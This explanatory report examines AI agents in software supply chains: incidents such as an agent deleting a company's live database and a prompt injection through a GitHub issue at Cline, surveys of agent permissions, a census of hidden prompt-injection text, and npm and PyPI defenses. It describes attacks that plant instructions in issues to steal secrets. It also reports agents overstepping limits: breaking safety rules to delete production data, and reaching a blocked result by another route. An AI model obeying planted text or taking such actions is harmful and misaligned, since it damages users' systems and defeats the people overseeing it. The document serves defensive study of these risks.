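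According to Crane's post, when asked to explain itself, the agent wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent sent the request, because a language model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whatever the cause. If the agent had those rules while it worked, they did not stop it. The token did not limit what the agent could do to the live system.

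PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its unreleased models, while being tested, had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Do agents add a new risk?

Many readers of Crane's post blamed Crane, as *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) describes. They saw an ordinary access-control failure at PocketOS. In their view, a company that leaves a token for its live database within reach of test work, and keeps its backups in the same place as the data, could also lose everything to a careless employee or a faulty script.

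The same argument applies to Cline. Khan and Snyk both say that the individual weaknesses were already well known. Snyk compares the case with a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, in which attackers got into the build process through a badly configured workflow, with no agent involved. On the news site LWN, in a discussion of the grith.ai post, a reader called excors blamed the software around the model for turning untrustworthy output into sensitive actions, and wrote that the same software would be just as dangerous around "echo", a command that only repeats its input.

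The comparison with echo is only partly right, as excors explained. Websites convert what visitors type into a harmless form, which works because programmers know exactly which characters cause trouble. Excors doubts that anyone can reliably constrain a language model's output in this way. Another reader, kleptog, pointed out that developers can force a model to answer in a fixed format, which helps when the task is narrow, but an agent that can run any command has no such format. Limiting what the agent can do would still work, but excors thinks few developers want to.

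An agent is also far easier to approach than a person with the same rights. The axios attacker spent about two weeks winning one maintainer's trust. At Cline, anyone could post an issue that the agent would read and act on without approval. When Khan tested the weakness on the copy, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction in every attempt. Later models may resist better, but an attacker can keep trying with almost no effort. Khan concludes that agents give attackers a new way into release systems, which they could previously reach only by contributing code, hijacking a maintainer or exploiting a misconfigured workflow.

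The dispute becomes clearer if one changes the agent and the credential separately in each incident.

| Incident | Same credentials, no agent | Same agent, narrower credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | The attacker needs another way into the repository's workflows | The attacker can publish only nightly builds |
| LiteLLM, October | Much the same, if another program stores the token | The attacker can only propose changes in some repositories |
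| PocketOS | The data survives unless a person or script makes the same mistake | The agent can delete only test data |

Narrower credentials would have greatly reduced the damage in all three incidents, so the critics are right that the credentials' scope determined its size. Removing the agent would have made the Cline and PocketOS incidents less likely but would have done little for LiteLLM, where the attacker took a stored token. An agent mainly changes how likely misuse of a credential is and how many people can cause it. A token that was tolerably safe when only a careful maintainer used it can become unsafe, with the same rights, when an agent that reads strangers' messages can reach it.

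Companies may also create broader credentials than they otherwise would because it is hard to know in advance what an agent will need, and LiteLLM's platform may be an example. Surveys would be needed to measure how often projects give agents more rights than they need, since three incidents are too few.

The evidence that agents are worse than people is weaker for damage that involves no attacker. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 such cases, but Cyera sells security products for AI systems, and a count of accidents can't show how often agents cause them without the number of tasks that agents completed safely. People also delete live databases, and finding out whether agents or people do so more often would require comparing the two with the same access rights and the same work.

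## Surveys of the permissions AI agents hold in software repositories

In 2026 several research groups examined tens of thousands of workflows that run AI agents. They also examined the outside tools that agents use and 142.7 million issues, comments and proposed code changes that agents might read. They found that most workflows in which an agent responds to issues or comments do not state what the agent's token may do. In one large sample, strangers could probably influence about 500 workflows. Attacks hidden in the text that agents read were very rare.

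### Granted, reachable and misused permissions

An agent can hold a permission that strangers cannot reach. Suppose Ana runs an agent that sorts the bug reports for package a, and its token lets it change both labels and code, although sorting requires changing only the labels. If the agent reads reports that anyone can post, strangers may be able to influence how it uses the token, so they can reach both permissions. If it starts only at Ana's request and reads only text that she wrote, strangers can reach neither. Misuse occurs when somebody gets the agent to do something Ana did not want, or when the agent does it by mistake.

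Workflow files show many of the permissions that projects grant to AI agents, but to find out what outsiders can reach, researchers must also work out who can start each workflow and whose text the agent reads. Evidence of misuse comes from logs, attempted attacks and incident reports. A project may therefore grant excessive permissions that outsiders cannot exploit, or be open to attack without ever having had an incident.

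### What workflow files declare

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched for agents in the workflows of 196,938 active GitHub repositories, chosen without regard to whether the projects used AI. It found that 6,345 (3.2%) had used an agentic workflow at some point, and 4,598 still had one in early October 2026. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old and 2.6% among older ones.

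The repositories contained 9,265 current agentic workflows. About 38% appeared to review code and 34% to sort issues, while only 6% wrote code. Reviewing and sorting usually require only permission to read the repository and post comments or labels, so most of these agents should be able to work with narrow permissions.

Many projects restrict who can start an agent but do not specify what it may do. Among workflows that respond to issues or comments, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% declare the permissions of the job's token. Workflows that run on a schedule or that someone starts manually show the opposite pattern.

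The other 81% do not necessarily have excessive rights. When a file declares no permissions, the job receives the defaults from the repository's or organisation's settings, which may be broad or narrow and which outsiders usually cannot see. Workflows that don't use agents often omit permissions too. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) suggests that workflows in general start with the default permissions and that developers refine them over time. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) found declared permissions in 33% of ordinary workflows and in under 1% of the files that give agents their instructions, but the second figure comes from a detection method that Madatha calls fragile.

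GitHub normally limits jobs that outsiders start by proposing a change, but one type of trigger lifts those limits and can expose the repository's secrets. Ogenrwot and colleagues found 327 agentic workflows that use this trigger, of which about 147 (45%) do not restrict who can start the agent.

These figures describe what the files declare, and the researchers did not observe the workflows running. They also missed agents that workflows call through a file in another repository. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed 96% of the matches for ready-made agent Actions but only 82% of those for typed commands.

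Some limits on an agent exist only as requests in its instructions. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a developer writes settings and plain-language instructions in one file, which a program turns into an ordinary workflow. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay et al., 2026) describes a project that told its agent to post at most one comment and also set a limit of one in the settings. The setting would stop a second comment even if the model ignored the instruction.

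Of the 288 files whose instructions the researchers classified, only 9.4% included instructions on how to treat prompt injection. The other files may still be protected, since the researchers did not look for protection in the settings. A written warning is a weak defence because the model reads it alongside the attacker's text.

### What starts the agents, and what they may produce

*GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,014 workflows built with GitHub's system, from 5,051 repositories, and 4,112,526 records of their runs between August 2025 and September 2026. GitHub deletes detailed logs of public workflows after at most 90 days, so the dataset has usable logs for only 562,877 run attempts, from 6,040 workflows, or about a quarter of the workflows collected.

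The table shows the most common triggers among the workflows with logs. One workflow can have several triggers.

| What started the run | Workflows | Logged runs | Share of logged runs | Runs per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A schedule | 4,766 | 252,691 | 45% | 53 |
| A proposed change, with the main repository's rights | 59 | 73,594 | 13% | 1,247 |
| A proposed change, ordinary trigger | 365 | 61,224 | 11% | 168 |
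| A comment | 171 | 58,312 | 10% | 341 |
| A person, by hand | 971 | 46,165 | 8% | 48 |
| Activity on an issue | 304 | 26,719 | 5% | 88 |

Of the workflows with logs, 79% ran on a schedule, which suggests that strangers have little to do with most of these agents. However, issues, comments and proposed changes started 39% of the runs. The trigger that can expose a repository's secrets appears in only 59 workflows but accounts for 13% of the runs. The table does not show how many runs strangers started, because project members and bots also post comments and propose changes.

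Agents that run on a schedule can also be exposed to text from strangers. An agent that runs every night to sort new issues reads whatever people posted during the day.

Each source file in GitHub's system declares the agent's permissions and its permitted outputs, such as posting a comment or proposing a change. The GH-AWTrace dataset preserves the workflows generated from these files, but its paper gives no totals for permissions or outputs, so it does not show what share of the agents could change code. The closest figures come from Ogenrwot and colleagues, who found that 51% of 1,120 source files set their own rules for the agent's network access and 3% explicitly configured an isolated environment. The others may rely on the system's defaults.

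Limits did take effect in some of the logged runs. In one, a policy stopped the agent from reading an issue, and the agent reported that it could not finish. In another, a rule blocked the command an agent chose to publish a summary, so the agent published it another way. Repository settings stopped a third agent from proposing a change directly, so it saved the change separately and opened an issue about it, and a maintainer later refined and merged the work. None of this was harmful, but blocking a command does not remove an ability if the agent is permitted to do the same thing another way.

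### How many agents strangers could influence

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, studied 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Each workflow used an Action from a list of AI-related Actions. Their program reads workflow files to trace whether text from outsiders can reach a model and affect what the workflow does. It found such a route in 881 workflows. In 362 of these (41%), an effective check, such as a list of permitted users, blocked outsiders.

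The program flagged the remaining 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed each one by hand and judged 496 to be exposed and 23 to be false alarms. The exposed workflows make up 3.7% of the sample and belong to 440 repositories.

The reviewers judged exposure from the files without attacking live projects, so some of the 496 may be hard to exploit in practice, for example because the workflow fails whenever it runs. The researchers also checked 400 alerts that only other tools had raised and found 13 real problems that their own program had missed.

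A stranger could influence changes on GitHub, such as labels, comments or edits, in 391 (79%) of the exposed workflows, and commands or other tools in 307 (62%). The study includes no count of the workflows that could lead to a package release. Counting them would require tracing what else each job can reach. At Cline, for example, an agent that could not change code still put publishing tokens within a stranger's reach.

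In 419 cases (84%), an ordinary script acted on the model's answer. For example, a workflow might ask a model to choose a label for an issue, then run a script that applies it. The model needs no tools or token of its own, because the script has the permissions. A survey that covered only agents' own permissions would miss most of these cases.

Projects have been slow to fix the 496 cases. Other people had already reported 153 of them publicly, but these remained unfixed. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the 343 new cases and found no private channel for reporting 102 of them. They received 26 replies, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases when the study appeared.

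### A few shared Actions

A few maintainers can reach a large share of the npm registry, and agentic workflows also rely heavily on a few components. Wang and colleagues analysed 1,033 Actions from GitHub's AI category and related searches. They classed 160 as agentic, meaning that the model can use tools, and 572 as model-assisted, meaning that the model only returns an answer. The other 301 did not use a language model. A language model classified the Actions from their documentation and settings, and its answers matched the researchers' own in 96% of the fields they checked in a sample of 100.

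One coding agent's Action appeared in 5,212 workflows, or 39% of the sample. The researchers report 7,258 references to the ten most widely used Actions, but the ten counts they list add up to 7,858. Either total is more than half the number of workflows in the sample. The sample contains only workflows that use such Actions, so it leaves out agents run through typed commands. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that agents run this way are becoming more common, while the share of new agentic workflows using an AI company's ready-made Action fell from 74% in spring 2025 to 42% in summer 2026.

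Only 21 of the 1,033 Actions (2%), and two of the ten most used, had explicit controls on who may trigger them. Those two include the most popular Action and together appear in about 5,700 workflows, so the share of workflows with such controls available is far higher than 2%. Projects can still omit the controls or set them to let anyone trigger the Action.

Wang and colleagues also counted the exposed cases for each Action. Dividing these counts by the number of workflows that use each Action gives very different rates.

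| Type of Action | Controls on who may trigger it | Workflows using it | Judged exposed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent A | yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Coding agent B | yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Coding agent C | no | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Coding agent D | no | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| Model that returns an answer | no | 795 | 393 | 49% |

Exposure was much rarer where the Action itself offered controls. Part of the difference probably comes from how people use each Action. Summarising new issues from the public, for example, always involves strangers' text. Even so, 335 of the 362 workflows that kept strangers out did so at least partly with the Action's own controls, and few projects had added a check themselves.

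A widely used Action also creates a risk separate from prompt injection. An attacker who moves its version labels to malicious code, as happened with Trivy's Actions, can reach every workflow that uses those labels. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that issue- and comment-triggered workflows pinned only 24% of their agent Actions to an exact revision. If the same share of the 5,212 workflows that use the most popular Action pinned it this way, moving its labels could affect about 4,000 of them at their next run.

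A correction to a workflow template does not reach existing copies of it. GitHub corrected a weakness in one of its official workflow templates in February 2026, but 93 of the 519 flagged workflows still used the old version. More than 100 others had copied or adapted an AI company's example that had a similar weakness.

GitHub's system for agentic workflows also lets a project use a source file from another repository. Khelifi and Oukhay found that 108 of 365 projects (30%) did so. When such a project regenerates its workflow, it receives any changes to that file, including changes to the agent's permissions.

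### Tool servers that change under the same name

Agents also depend on tools that run outside the repository, and many connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server offers an agent tools, such as one for searching a database, and may run with the user's credentials. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 with more than one published version.

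| Change between versions | Servers | Share of 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or network address | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| A new meaning or destination under the same identifiers | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| A move to a different host under the same name | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls the changes in the second row silent. Many are only rewritten descriptions, and Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine. But neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and an installed client receives no notice. If a user gave an agent access to a tool on one company's server, the agent could later send requests to another company's server instead.

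Pinning a version offers less protection on the MCP registry than on npm, because a remote tool server can change its behaviour without publishing a new version. The registry also does not record tool definitions. Kraishan's figures therefore probably understate how often tools change.

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for weaknesses. Most of the scanner's warnings about excessive access were wrong, and after correction only about 0.2% of servers appeared to have this problem. About 7% accepted network connections without checking who was making them. These estimates are rough because one person judged the sample of warnings used for the corrections. The median server had one star on GitHub, which suggests little use, and the census does not measure how many agents rely on each server.

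### How often people try to misuse an agent

GitHub does not display certain text in issues and comments, but an agent that reads the original file receives it. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, comments and proposed changes for hidden text addressed to AI. Language models narrowed the search to 5,251 items, which the researchers reviewed by hand. The models had labelled 1,019 of these as attacks, but the researchers agreed with only 32. The researchers also found 11 attacks that the models had classified as something else.

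| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of a review | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting or identifying other people's agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items, but they were often deliberate. Twenty-four addressed an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorted issues, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so their writers had probably read the workflow file. The most common aim, in 19 cases, was to steal the agent's secrets.

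Nakibly and Babo report that agents on GitHub commonly receive a token, and that those in automated jobs often have secrets and can run commands, but they did not measure what permissions the targeted agents held. To test whether the attacks could work, they gave all 43 attacks to five models with imitation tools that recorded requests without carrying them out. Four models never complied, while the smallest and fastest model complied with eight attacks (19%). Projects may well choose a small model for an agent that runs on every new issue. Each model responded only once to each attack, and the researchers' instructions only approximated those of the real projects, so the true success rate could be higher or lower.

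The count covers only hidden text, so it would have missed an attack in a visible issue title, where Cline was vulnerable. Coverage of comments was also limited, because the archive used for the census held only about 2% of new issues in August 2026. The census therefore gives a minimum number of attempts. It does not show how many succeeded.

Ordinary uses of hidden text may give attackers a new way to use an agent's permissions. Between June and September 2026, projects' use of hidden notes to coordinate their own agents rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and proposed changes. In ten projects, 47 of these notes recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can write a similar note, so a stranger could approve a change if an agent accepted the note without checking who wrote it. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's own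 notes, and they did not examine whether the agents check who wrote them.

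## What registries changed and which part of the risk each change reduces

If a project doesn't declare what its agent's token may do, the token gets the platform's default permissions. Since late 2025, npm and PyPI have tightened many of their defaults and rules for publishing, mostly in response to worms and hijacked accounts. The changes apply to AI agents too, because agents publish and install with the same credentials and tools as people.

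A registry can limit the damage from a stolen credential by reducing how many packages the credential can publish, how long it works, how long it takes to detect and remove a malicious version, or what share of users fetch and run a new version immediately. The table matches each change to the factor it mainly reduces.

| In force | Change | Factor it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | npm revokes classic tokens | Lifetime of the credential |
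| 22 May 2026 | npm offers staged publishing | Time before detection |
| 8 July 2026 | npm 12 stops running setup scripts by default | Share of users who run a new version at once |
| 31 July 2026 | npm tokens that skip two-factor authentication can no longer manage accounts | Lifetime of the credential |
| Planned for January 2027 | The same tokens can no longer publish directly | Packages per credential |
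| By April 2026 | PyPI's trusted publishing | Lifetime of the credential |
| By April 2026 | PyPI's automatic quarantine | Time before detection |
| Depends on the installation tool | Delayed installation | Share of users who fetch at once |

### The end of npm's classic tokens

npm's classic tokens were long-lived, and developers often reused them. npm stopped issuing them on 5 November 2025 and planned to revoke the existing ones two weeks later, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025). Gooding (2026) reports in *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* that npm revoked them on 9 December. The login sessions that replaced classic tokens for manual publishing lasted two hours at first, but npm extended them to 12 hours within days because many users complained.

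A shorter token lifetime helps most when a thief waits before using a stolen token. With npm's default lifetime of seven days, the token that Cline failed to revoke on 9 February 2026 would have expired before the attack on 17 February. A token with the 90-day maximum could easily have still been valid. But maintainers whose nightly jobs need a token would have to replace a seven-day token every week, so many will presumably choose the longer lifetime. Neither lifetime would have slowed the worm of August 2026, which spread within hours.

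### Staged publishing

Staged publishing holds a new version in npm's queue until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. The consultancy Private DevOps explains that any credential that can publish can also submit a version to the queue, but neither a token nor a workflow's temporary identity can approve one.

npm began scanning new versions for malware in July 2026, and since September a maintainer cannot approve a version until the scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). If the scan or the maintainer catches a malicious version before it is approved, nobody can download it.

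If npm had accepted only staged versions from TanStack's hijacked workflow, all 84 malicious versions would have waited for a person to approve them. npm's approval is also harder to fake than LiteLLM's was in October, when the attacker met a two-person rule with two engineers' stolen tokens. Staging would probably not have stopped the axios attacker, who controlled the maintainer's computer and account. It also fails if a maintainer approves a build without noticing that it was tampered with.

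Maintainers have to opt in to staged publishing, except for workflows registered as trusted publishers since 3 September 2026. For those, staging is the default and direct publishing requires an extra permission. Workflows registered before the feature existed can still publish directly until a maintainer changes the setting.

### Setup scripts in npm 12

npm 12, which blocks setup scripts by default, lets users approve them package by package. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes a command that lists the blocked scripts. npm writes the user's decisions into the project's configuration file, so everybody who works on the project can share them. By default, npm 12 also refuses dependencies that come from a Git repository or a web address instead of the registry.

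This change reduces the number of people whose machines run a malicious version's code during installation, before any program has used the package, but not the number who download it. It stops code like the August worm's, but would not have stopped the malicious code in chalk, which ran in website visitors' browsers. Several popular packages don't work without their install scripts, so some projects will allow a few.

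The list of allowed packages is a weaker safeguard when an AI agent installs the packages. An agent that can edit a project's files can also add a package to the list, unless somebody reviews the change.

### Tokens that skip two-factor authentication

Until 31 July 2026, an npm token that skips two-factor authentication could also manage the account. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, a thief could have used one to create more tokens or add a maintainer. Revoking the stolen token would not have removed either. The European Commission faced the same problem when a thief used its stolen cloud key to create another. npm now requires a second factor to create tokens, add maintainers, or change a package's trusted publishers.

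npm plans to go further and stop these tokens from publishing directly. GitHub announced this in July 2026 for around January 2027 and repeated the target on 18 September in *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026). A thief with such a token could then submit a version but could not release it, so the number of packages that the token can publish on its own would fall to zero. Maintainers can make the switch early with a stage-only token, although a thief could still use one to change which existing version most users receive.

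The 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed give a rough idea of the benefit. A setting that blocks all uploads by token would have stopped the 20 malicious releases that came from stolen tokens but none of the 21 that came from hijacked accounts. Six of those 20 were on PyPI, so npm's planned change would have stopped at most 14 of the 35 malicious npm releases.

Since June 2026, npm has guarded against hijacked accounts by making a high-impact account read-only for 72 hours after someone changes its email address or uses a recovery code, according to GitHub. In September, npm extended the recovery-code hold to all accounts. The axios attacker changed the account's email address before publishing, so the email rule would probably have blocked the malicious releases. An attacker could avoid that rule by leaving the address unchanged.

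### Trusted publishing and quarantine on PyPI

PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the beginning of 2024. It recommends trusted publishing over stored tokens because trusted publishing uses tokens that expire after 15 minutes, so a thief has little time to use one. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the March 2026 attack, as did Telnyx, a communications company whose Python library was hit in the same campaign. Trusted publishing did not protect LiteLLM in October, when the attacker released a malicious version through the company's own pipeline.

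Quarantine stops people from installing a project while PyPI's staff investigate it, without deleting anything. Reports from trusted reporters carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine automatically. PyPI says this happened with Telnyx and gives the times for both projects.

| Project | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 hour 19 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
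| Telnyx | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |

The automatic quarantine was slower than the LiteLLM quarantine at both steps. Two incidents are too few to judge the system, and LiteLLM is a very popular package that drew 13 user reports. But automation can only shorten the wait for PyPI's staff, and it cannot start until somebody notices the malicious version and reports it.

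PyPI now also freezes older releases, according to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026), a personal blog post. Without the freeze, somebody with a publishing credential could add a malicious file to a version that careful users had already pinned. A lock file that records each file's fingerprint also protects against this.

### Waiting before installing a new release

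PyPI recommends that users wait a few days before installing a new release, but it does not enforce the delay, which is a setting in the tool that installs packages. The Python tool uv already had this setting in spring 2026, and PyPI expected pip, the standard tool, to gain an equivalent in April. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026. pnpm, an alternative to npm's installation tool, has waited one day by default since version 11, although it will install a newer version if no older one fits the project's requirements.

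Waiting a few days before installing new releases would have avoided most known attacks. The malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. Three days would have worked as well as seven, because every release with a known removal time was removed within two and a half days.

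Delays conflict with urgent security fixes because a fix is also a new release. If a tool waits three days, a project keeps a flaw for three more days, often when attackers can already find it by reading the fix. Dependabot therefore skips the delay for security updates, and PyPI advises users to combine delays with a scanner that finds known flaws. Skipping the delay works only if somebody has publicly recorded the release as a fix, so a fix released without an advisory waits as long as any other release.

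Delays also rely on somebody detecting the attack while everybody else waits. Automated scanners flagged the malicious code in the axios and Cline attacks within about 15 minutes. But the first report PyPI received about LiteLLM came from an engineer who had installed it and whose laptop then froze. If that engineer's tools had waited three days to install it, someone else would have had to report the attack, possibly much later.

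The same setting can cover AI agents, because they use the same installation tools as the developer. The security company Bloom Security estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). Bloom's customers may not be typical, and the figures do not show how many packages the same people would have installed without agents. Even so, an agent that installs several hundred packages a month has many chances to install a bad release, and a person is unlikely to check every package.

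### Refusing releases that look unusual

Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional rule that compares a new release with earlier ones and refuses it if the evidence of its origin is weaker, for example because the attestation is missing. The rule would have refused both malicious axios versions.

Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages and found that it blocked the latest version of 16. One release caused 14 of those failures. It was a security fix for an old version of semver, a package that compares version numbers. A maintainer had published the fix by hand instead of through the usual workflow, and the rule could not distinguish this from a release published with a stolen credential.

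The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. It cannot protect packages that have never supplied any evidence, and Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have satisfied it in 15 of the 17 cases with the access they already had. A one-day delay alone would have kept out 12 of the 17.

### How many packages use the new controls

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that attestation adoption ranged from 2.0% to 6.6% across npm, PyPI, RubyGems and the Rust registry. Santos-Grueiro found much higher adoption on npm, at 51% of popular packages and 26% of randomly chosen ones, but counted only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. Most packages on a registry are probably less active than that. The higher figures better represent the packages that people install often, and the lower ones better represent the registry as a whole.

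Attestations only show that some releases came from a workflow. To remove the risk from stolen tokens, a project also has to refuse tokens, which axios had not done. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, 18 of the 26 Rust packages with a trusted publisher refused them. npm also lets projects refuse tokens and recommends it, but does not turn this setting on automatically when a maintainer registers a workflow. GitHub's announcements don't give the number of packages that use staged publishing.

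There appears to be no controlled before-and-after study of any of these changes. One would be hard to design because npm made several changes within a few months while attackers were also changing their methods. The August 2026 worm, the largest recent wave, began four days after npm restricted the tokens that skip two-factor authentication. This does not prove the changes failed, since the worm might have spread further without them. Santos-Grueiro's replay is the best available evidence, but it assumes that the attackers would have acted the same way with the controls in place.

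### Malicious releases from trusted workflows

Attackers can get around token controls by taking over the workflow. This is why TanStack's malicious versions carried valid attestations. On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to release at least 32 packages through trusted publishing, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Together, those packages had about 80,000 downloads a week.

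Santos-Grueiro's census of npm attacks from April 2023 to September 2026 includes 4,229 malicious versions. Of these, 119 (about 3%), from 46 packages, came through a project's own trusted publisher. The package count is probably too low, because TanStack and Red Hat alone account for 74 packages.

On 9 September 2026, an attacker with access to a maintainer's account released two malicious versions of an npm package that provides an MCP server, according to a CloudSEK investigation summarised in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026). The first version was broken. The second had a valid attestation and was the package's latest version for about 36 minutes. CloudSEK also found the campaign's code in at least 65 public repositories, but no evidence that the campaign had compromised any organisation.

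npm 12's block on setup scripts would not have stopped the malicious code, which ran when a user started the server rather than during installation. Anyone with permission to change the repository could publish a release. If the workflow had been limited to staging releases, making one public would have required a second factor. CloudSEK advised users to pin the corrected version and treat any lock file that names the malicious version as a sign of compromise. It also advised projects to set an alert for changes to the triggers of their release workflow.

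In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed that attackers could have taken over more than 1,500 npm packages through trusted publishing without stealing a credential. Together, the packages had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

npm had been recognising some trusted repositories by name, and a name can pass to a new owner. Since 2 October, a newly registered workflow has to publish successfully within 48 hours. npm then ties the registration to the repository's permanent identity. If the workflow misses the deadline, the registration expires and the maintainer has to create a new one. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw affected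 only registrations that had never published a release. Zorz points out that GitHub's statement does not say whether it also tied older, already used registrations to permanent identities.

Bloom had reported the problem on 6 June, so the fix took almost four months. In April, GitHub (2026) had already announced permanent identities for workflows that log in to cloud services, to deal with the same risk of reused names.

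### Limits on workflows that outsiders can start

npm recently stopped accepting trusted releases from workflows that run in response to a comment. It already refused trusted releases from workflows started by the trigger that gives outsiders' proposed changes the main repository's rights. An agent that starts when somebody comments on an issue therefore cannot use its job's temporary identity to publish any npm package, even if the commenter persuades it to try.

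Since June 2026, GitHub has also limited the ability of less trusted workflows to modify temporary files that other workflows use. Such files had given an outsider a way to reach Cline's publishing tokens. GitHub also announced that from 2 December 2026 it would block the workflow trigger for outsiders' proposed changes by default in all public repositories. Ogenrwot and colleagues had found 327 agentic workflows that used this trigger.

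### Maintainers' objections and the registries' replies

Many maintainers are volunteers, and the end of classic tokens gave them extra work. Gooding quotes Adam Jones, a developer who objected that trusted publishing could not be used for a package's first release and that maintainers had to register each existing package by hand on npm's website. With short-lived tokens, a maintainer with a hundred repositories might have to replace a hundred stored secrets every few months. GitHub had said it was spacing out the changes to give people time to adapt, but command-line support for managing the new tokens arrived on the same day the old ones stopped working.

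npm has answered some of these complaints. Since February 2026 a maintainer has been able to register many packages in one operation, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). A package can now have up to ten trusted workflows, so a project that publishes test and regular versions separately no longer needs a token for one of them. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) removed another reason to keep a token by letting workflows move version labels. Each such addition also gives a workflow more power, which is presumably why npm leaves that permission off by default.

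Staged publishing slows releases. Private DevOps notes that a release of 12 packages needs 12 approvals, and that release tools may need changes if they expect a package to be public immediately. Urgent fixes also have to wait if the only maintainer is asleep or on holiday. Projects can avoid these delays only by publishing directly, which gives up the protection of staging. GitHub still allows direct publishing but recommends using only staged publishing.

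Other maintainers object to being tied to a few large companies. In *NPM to implement staged publishing after turbulent shift off classic tokens*, an online discussion among programmers, the user veeti asked how soon everybody would have to publish through Microsoft, which owns GitHub. According to its documentation, PyPI has limited resources and will support only platforms that meet its security standards and that enough of its users publish from. It accepts GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState.

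npm added a third platform, CircleCI, in April 2026. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) says that trusted publishing now covers a large majority of npm publishers by the platform they use. It still excludes projects that run their jobs on their own machines, and npm does not create attestations for releases from CircleCI. A project that leaves GitHub for independence may therefore lose a signal that its users check.

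Some maintainers doubt that trusted publishing is safer. In *publishing securely on npm*, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, rates publishing by hand with a strong second factor as the most secure choice for many projects. It considers automated publishing more complex and harder to inspect, but concedes that publishing by hand can slow larger teams. Following its advice would have avoided the workflow takeover at TanStack. But the attackers who hijacked chalk and axios got in through the maintainers themselves, which publishing by hand does not prevent.

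Nicholas Zakas, who created the code-checking tool ESLint, argues that npm has focused too much on credentials. He compares stolen credentials to stolen credit cards, which banks accept as inevitable and handle by watching for unusual purchases. Gooding reports that Zakas wants npm to flag releases from unusual locations and require extra verification when a release departs from a package's normal pattern. These checks would examine how a package was published, whereas npm's malware scan examines its contents. The axios attack might have triggered such a check, because the malicious version bypassed the project's usual workflow.

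## Published guidance on giving agents publishing and deployment rights

npm can restrict what a token does, but Ana decides whether to give an agent that token in the first place. In 2026 security agencies, a standards institute, GitHub and researchers all published advice that bears on such decisions. They agree on most points, and very little of the advice is compulsory.

### Who issued the advice and whom it binds

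The most detailed document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. It is non-binding advice for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice would rule out letting an agent release a widely used package, which is hardly low-risk. But the agencies also give long instructions for controlling agents with considerable rights, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further.

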